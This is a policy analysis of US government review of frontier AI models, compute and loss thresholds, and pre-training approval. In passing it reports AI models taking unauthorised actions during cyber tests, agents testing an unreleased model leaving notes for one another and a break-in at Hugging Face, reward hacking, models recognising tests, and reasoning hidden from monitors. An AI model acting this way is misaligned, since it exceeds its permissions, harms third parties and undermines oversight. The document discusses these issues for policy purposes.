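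OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", but called it the strongest path to a broader release within weeks.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

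OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That day Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He didn't say what the changes were. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

### The unpublished framework

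On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

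Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on a White House meeting the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to ready for launch as possible, which rules out review of early checkpoints. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and the developer's staff would have limited access to it. If this is accurate, the framework would briefly restrict internal deployment.

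The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The accord and the outside auditors

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported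 that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a new task force that oversees the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the first deadlines, which the SI Force and the six companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected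 ways.

The auditors have no deadline, and, unlike under the MONITOR Act, developers do not have to wait for the findings before releasing a model.

### How the practice compares with an industrial gate

The table compares the three episodes with the parts of a full gate in nuclear or offshore regulation, and with three protections that normally accompany such a gate. The accord has no column because it contains no gate.

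| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None before release; Commerce acted afterwards | A government request just before launch | Developer volunteers a model before release |
| Object | Two named models | Three versions of one model | Closed models above a classified threshold |
| Submission | New safeguards, after the order | Access for testing, and experts to answer questions | Access for up to 30 days |
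| Criterion | "Diversion risks", with no published test | Not published | Classified benchmarks; other terms reportedly undefined |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Unclear; several offices took part | Reportedly a mix of officials |
| Power to refuse or revoke | Export licence requirement | No formal order, but export controls in the background | None in the order, but the same background threat |
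| Stated reasons | No specific details in the first letter | A general security concern | Unknown |
| Appeal | A customer's lawsuit | None known | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Statutory basis | Export control law, used in a new way | None cited | None cited for requiring a review |

The government had enough power to make companies cooperate. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary pathway. He also confirmed that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licence applications, but Commerce can send an is-informed letter without their formal agreement.

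The process for challenging a decision is much weaker than in nuclear licensing. ONR offers no statutory appeal either, but it gives written reasons, so a rejected applicant knows what to fix and has something to show a court. Anthropic had to work out the government's concerns from conversations.

Secrecy is easier to defend for a hacking benchmark, because publishing it might help developers train models to pass it and might reveal which attacks the government fears most. Those reasons don't explain why the definitions, the timetable and the list of officials who make the decision should also be secret.

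### Licensing without law, or voluntary cooperation?

Critics from both parties call this a licensing system that Congress never approved. The Center for American Progress argues that the president now controls which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. Each step looks modest alone, but after the Anthropic order every other developer knew what might happen if it refused. The think tank also worries that, under secret rules, an administration could show favouritism by giving one party's national committee early access before an election, or by holding back a model while a competitor in which the president has invested goes ahead. It notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since early in the year.

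Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the "de facto licensing regime" looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Smaller companies complain that they cannot read the rules, which their largest competitors helped to shape. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), leading developers may have little commercial choice but to participate if federal agencies start to expect it of their contractors.

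The administration responds that companies make their own release decisions and that the security threat is real. Officials can point to the text of the order and to their work with OpenAI on GPT-5.6, which was already under way before the letter to Anthropic. Kessler said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, and he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

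The critics are more convincing when they question whether the process is voluntary. A White House official said no permission was required, but days later Kessler reminded companies what Commerce could do to those that skipped the voluntary route. OpenAI may well have cooperated anyway, but a developer that preferred to refuse would have had good reason to hesitate. The security argument is harder to dismiss, so most of the disagreement is about procedure. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

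### What the episode shows about feasibility

The government can stop a widely used model quickly if the developer hosts it and complies. Anthropic removed Fable 5, which it said had reached hundreds of millions of people, on the day it received the letter. The delays were short by industrial standards. Fable was unavailable for about two and a half weeks, Mythos returned for some users after two weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after its preview began. Altman expected the next review to go more smoothly.

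These figures understate the total work, because the government had started looking at both companies' models before the restrictions began. They also come from only two developers, each with the money and staff to negotiate with cabinet secretaries. Neither case involved published weights, which pose a harder problem.

It is much harder to tell whether the reviews made anyone safer. Altman did not describe OpenAI's changes, and the government has not published the tests that GPT-5.6 passed. In July, the month after the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorised actions by that model against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. It recorded two by GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of OpenAI's model. The institute had switched off key safeguards and given the models internet access, so this is weak evidence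 that the American reviewers missed something. But outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers looked for such behaviour, because the criteria are not public.

A review just before launch can also miss harm that begins earlier. OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

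## Which models and companies would need permission?

A permission gate works only if the operator can tell, before the hazard exists, that the gate applies. It is clear whether a company is building a reactor or has brought petroleum aboard a platform, but a training run that will produce a dangerous model looks much like one that will produce a harmless one. Anyone drafting an AI law therefore has to pick something that officials can observe early and hope that it corresponds to danger. Most drafters have picked the amount of computation used in training.

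### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually achieves per second and by the length of the run. For example, 50,000 chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second need about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The company that runs the data centre may be able to check the figure, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists as an advantage of using compute. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, and each of them only once or twice a year.

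The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while American legislators have mostly chosen 10²⁶. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used 10²⁶, as does the FRONTIER Act. California's later law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and adds duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*.

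Nobody derived the 10²⁶-operation threshold from evidence of danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no research finding links that amount of compute to catastrophic potential. Most supporters of SB 1047 treated the threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4, so it was bound to become outdated.

### How a fixed line drifts

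As developers improve algorithms and data, the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that once took *C* FLOP takes *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, barely above the EU's threshold and far below the American one.

Threefold a year is towards the low end of current estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates roughly that rate from the falling price of running open models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI put the rate at around tenfold, counting post-training, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives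 a higher estimate still. The table applies Ho's best guess, both ends of his range and the threefold rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10× (best guess) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
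| 50× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

These estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to support long trends. Direct comparisons between models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median of about 10× a year, but individual cases ranged from 2× to 400×. Ho also reports a criticism that one of his earlier papers may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

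The gains from better algorithms may also depend on the size of the run. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that a decade of better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20 for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas an earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000. If so, the smallest numbers in the table are probably too low, since they assume that savings on large runs carry over to runs thousands of times smaller. The predicted drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ is much more likely to be right.

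Old capabilities get cheaper, but developers also spend more, so the number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows. Epoch AI projects that the number above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. The EU already faces this problem with its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The European Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to changing it.

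Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to control a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because developing a model with that ability costs less every year. If the aim is to examine models more capable than any yet in use, the threshold should rise as new models become more capable. Otherwise the regulator will spend its time on models that are already well understood.

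The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, lets the official in charge raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Under the same clause, the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower the threshold. Reviews must take place at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold over a two-year gap between reviews.

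### What the count leaves out

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, pretraining used roughly 99 percent of a model's training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that such training lets a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one that cost about $202 million under an older recipe. It concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. It predicts that compute will rise again once OpenAI has learned to do reinforcement learning at larger scale.

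The FRONTIER Act includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in its count of training operations, which closes the simplest loophole. But the count doesn't account for the fact that a given number of operations now produces a more capable model than it used to. A developer that does much of its training late may also cross the threshold only during post-training, so a permission decision made before the run would have to rely on a forecast of the total.

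Other items are harder to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the compute that generates artificial training data, or the work a developer repeats after a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. They also imagine a company using a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then training a successor that stays below the compute threshold. A legislator could settle each question, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their compute accounting around the answers.

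A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computation done when a model is used. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on each question, and a user can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one job. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it beat many frontier models of the time at mathematics and coding. For this reason, *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts training thresholds as a first screen, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

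Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Savings across a broad range of abilities are probably smaller, perhaps several-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and they run out as the student gets smaller. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, while its students scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion.

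A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's total. But the student's developer may not know that figure if the teacher belongs to a rival, and the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the teacher's compute. DeepSeek-R1 illustrates how a follower can stay below a compute threshold, however much DeepSeek relied on other companies' models. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The two performed similarly on some benchmarks, but only o1 would exceed the EU's threshold.

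### Measured capability

Instead of using a proxy, a law could apply to any model that scores high enough on a test of dangerous abilities. The White House framework does roughly this, using a classified hacking benchmark to help decide which models it covers. A test is a reasonable trigger for a gate at release because the model exists by then, but a developer cannot use one to find out whether it needs permission before training. Some researchers would predict capability from pretraining loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, but measuring that also requires a training run.

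Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. This could do real damage, because the public now relies heavily on developers to investigate their own models. Compulsory testing would weaken that incentive, but the law would then need some other trigger to decide who must test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on pausing AI development, keeps compute as the trigger and has regulators use test results to adjust the threshold.

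### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a company knows whether it is covered before it trains anything.

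They compare AI companies to banks. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does next, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. The safety of an AI service, they argue, similarly depends on continuous monitoring and on how the developer controls its other systems. Company-wide rules can cover the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, neither of which is a property of a model. Such rules can also cover risks that arise from combining models. For example, a company might have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be riskier than either alone.

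Overseeing the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, but the regulator can ask the company for periodic reports whatever it calls its products.

Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit to having no "very good answer" for a world in which dangerous models from smaller developers are common. *The California Report*, by contrast, considers generic developer-level thresholds undesirable in the current AI landscape.

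A regulator can use spending to decide which companies to watch, but a permission gate must also specify when a company has to stop and wait. Nuclear law handles these separately, with a site licence for the company and hold points for the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers disclose major decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, and those decisions could serve as stopping points. But developers would judge for themselves whether a gain was likely to be substantial, and they would rarely want to wait.

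The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It uses compute to determine who counts as a frontier developer, then revenue and spending over the previous 36 months to determine how much each developer must do.

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations, from the start of training | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on models and incidents |
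| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by an independent verification organisation |

The bill combines affiliates' figures and counts spending regardless of how the company books it, which addresses the most likely accounting tricks. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spends $12 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest one. Every tier also requires a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so a rich company that trained many models just below that threshold would have no obligations under the bill.

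### Harmless models caught, dangerous models missed

To avoid covering too many models, SB 1047 added a second condition to its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that the model must have cost more than $100 million to train. As chips became cheaper, ordinary models would cross 10²⁶ operations but be exempt because they cost less than that. The cost condition also makes the bill more likely to miss a dangerous model, because one trained efficiently could cost less than $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics feared that the bill might come to cover routine development and still miss small, capable models. A law that applied when *either* condition was met would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones.

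The burden of wrongly including a harmless model depends on what the rule requires. If developers only have to notify the regulator, the mistake means filling out an unnecessary form. If they need permission, it can leave a cluster idle for weeks and occupy some of the regulator's few experts. A dangerous model that the threshold misses gets no review in either case. This supports a low threshold for light duties such as notification and a higher one for permission, as long as the regulator can act on what it learns from the light duties.

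If the threshold misses a model, there is little time to correct the mistake. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The best ones that run on a home computer's graphics card trail by a year or less (*Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*). These lags suggest that an ability which justified a gate at the frontier may be widely available before a two-yearly review of the threshold takes place. They do not show that anyone can build such a model at home, because training a model takes far more computing than running it.

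Adjustable thresholds help if the regulator can raise or lower them quickly. Writing a yearly reduction into the statute would give companies more warning, but Congress would be guessing at the rate, since estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold. If the regulator instead adjusts the threshold after tests, it learns that the threshold was too high only after someone has trained a dangerous model below it.

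Registering training runs below the permission threshold could give regulators earlier warning. Developers of mid-sized runs would report their plans and later their results on a few standard tests, and the regulator could review any model that did unexpectedly well. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can similarly designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Registering large computing clusters would also help officials find unreported runs, but this could eventually fail. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, so monitoring large clusters would not detect the run.

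## What could a regulator approve before a training run begins?

A regulator needs grounds for granting or refusing permission for a training run. The objection that it has none, because nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, is partly right. A reactor vendor can submit calculations of how the plant will behave, whereas an AI developer's plan leaves out the model's capability, its most important property. But the objection exaggerates how much nuclear regulators know at the same stage.

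### How a safety report argues from a design

Before building a reactor, the developer has to argue in a preliminary safety report that the plant would survive the accidents in its design basis. For a water-cooled reactor, one of these is a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe. Engineers assume the pipe breaks and calculate what follows, rather than trying to predict when it will break. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, at about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and about 1.5 percent an hour later. Emergency cooling must remove enough of this heat to keep the metal tubes around the fuel from exceeding 1,204°C, the limit under American rules. If the calculated peak temperature stays below the limit, with an allowance for error, the design passes that part of the review.

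The argument depends on well-understood physics and on the accident having a worst case, since coolant cannot escape faster than the largest pipe allows.

Even so, nuclear regulators have let construction begin with safety questions open. American regulators can issue a construction permit while some safety features still need research, provided that the applicant identifies them and has a programme to resolve the questions before construction ends. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld such a permit for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan. Trade unions had argued that the regulator would find it hard to refuse an operating licence after the company had spent so much money, but the Court answered that the company was building at its own risk. Fermi 1 later received its licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

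### What a scaling law predicts

AI developers have one fairly reliable law to calculate with. It predicts a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*⁻ᵇ

- *L*(*C*) is the loss. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*.
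- *C* is the training compute in FLOP.
- *L*₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose.
- *a* is a constant that sets the size of the reducible part of the loss. It depends on the developer's methods and data.
- *b* is the exponent that determines how quickly the reducible part shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose that *b* is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. If *L*₀ is 1.5 and the reducible part is 0.5, the total falls from 2.0 to about 1.95. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, *e* raised to the power *L*, which here falls from 7.4 to 7.0. The model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly that of a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens before the increase and 7 after it. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million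 times the compute.

A developer can forecast a large model's final loss by training a series of small models with the planned recipe, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A regulator could therefore ask for a loss forecast before a large run, along with the results of the small runs used to make it.

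The constants hold only for one training recipe. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The models' pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated this improvement. OpenAI could make better forecasts because it could test each new recipe on small models first, so a regulator would need those test results as well as the published trend.

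### From loss to particular abilities

Even with a perfect loss forecast, the regulator would not know whether the model could break into a bank's computers. Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and only a tiny fraction of that text is about attacking computers, so a model could become much better at hacking while its loss barely changed.

Long tasks make prediction harder still. If an attack takes 50 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the attack in about 8 percent of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it in about 60 percent. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it shows how steady improvement in small skills can look like a sudden new ability. Salvador gives a broader example in *Certified Safe*. On MMLU,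 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, the best-known model from before 2020 scored 32 percent, not far above guessing. By 2024 the best models scored about 90 percent.

Some researchers forecast test scores directly, without forecasting loss first. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts from a release date how highly users will rate the leading models, then predicts from that rating how agents will score on benchmarks of programming, cybersecurity and AI research. It makes separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", meaning the effort put into the tools and prompts around the model. This method is useful for forecasting where the field will be in a year, but much less so for forecasting the results of one company's next run. It also assumes that past trends continue.

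The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift undermines laws built on the assumption that capability comes from larger pretraining runs.

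The sharpest recent jump in capability appeared in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

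GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, a regulator reviewing the plans for these models would have had little basis for predicting the result. OpenAI's falling loss might have suggested that a large advance was coming, but AISI, whose staff built the test, misjudged how long it would remain unbeaten.

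A regulator could copy the way nuclear engineers plan for a broken pipe. It could require the developer to assume, as the design basis, that the new model can hack its way out of a test environment, and to show that the developer's security and containment would hold anyway. The developer would not have to prove that the model will lack this ability. The weakness of this approach is that capability has no upper limit equivalent to a reactor's largest pipe, so somebody has to choose a margin above the best existing model. Zero Energy suggests that the margin should be generous.

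### A common limit on loss

In late 2026, two chief scientists argued in public about whether loss could serve as a limit in its own right. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying above each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Loss is partly attractive for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It is also useful to a regulator because a developer can forecast it before the run.

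OpenAI measures its models' loss on a private set of its own source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. The loss then fell steeply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki links a model at about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. At METR's recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

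So far, people have learned which abilities accompany a given loss value only after training. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki's range is therefore a reason for caution, but a regulator can't use it to determine which abilities to prepare for.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's losses too. The losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, then to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The table lists some of these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, as reported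 in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
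| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The top four rows show the first drawback Kaplan raised. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan calls loss a "lower bound" on capability, since later training can add a great deal to what the pretrained model can do. Across the whole table, though, the models with much lower loss are also much more capable, which supports Pachocki's position.

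The second drawback is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no lasting harm to the model. It might change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls near the end of pretraining, or train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning could then recover the lost performance. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't choose models for their low loss. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

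Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that assigns no probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. They think auditors who read the training code would catch anything this crude, but that it may be unclear whether a subtler change is cheating or ordinary research.

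The third drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan compares four recent Claude models in an automated audit in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two in between. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. The comparison also suggests only that larger base models behaved better after post-training. It doesn't show what happens when a company gives a small one far more reinforcement learning than usual.

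凤凰网 reports that, as loss falls, OpenAI's models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a loss limit, as one part of a wider scheme. They worry most about "overhang", in which companies keep finding better training methods that the limit stops them from using. The loss could then fall sharply as soon as somebody lifted or broke the limit. They propose restricting research on those methods as well. They also note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge compliance.

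Kaplan would rather combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These probably measure danger better than loss does, but they all need a trained model, so a regulator can't use them to decide whether a run should start. Before the run, the best number a regulator can get is the forecast loss. If the actual loss turns out far from the forecast, that is a good warning that the developer doesn't understand its run as well as it told the regulator, but it would be a mistake to treat loss as a safety standard.

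### What a developer can show in advance

Much of the danger during training depends on the developer's precautions, which an inspector can examine before the first chip starts work.

Security is the clearest case. Belfield cites RAND's five-level scale of protection for model weights. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff. An inspector can hire people to attempt a break-in and refuse permission if they succeed. A company can also tolerate waiting for better security. In late November 2026, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on weight security and alignment research.

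Containment means keeping the model away from outside systems during training and internal testing. Reinforcement learning often gives a model tools and lets it run code, so containment matters well before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A developer can test its barriers in advance by having its strongest existing model attack them, since if that model gets out, the next one probably will too.

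The choice of training data can also change what a model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot found that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. This doubled the failure rate, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 percent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain that the new model would otherwise have made over the old one.

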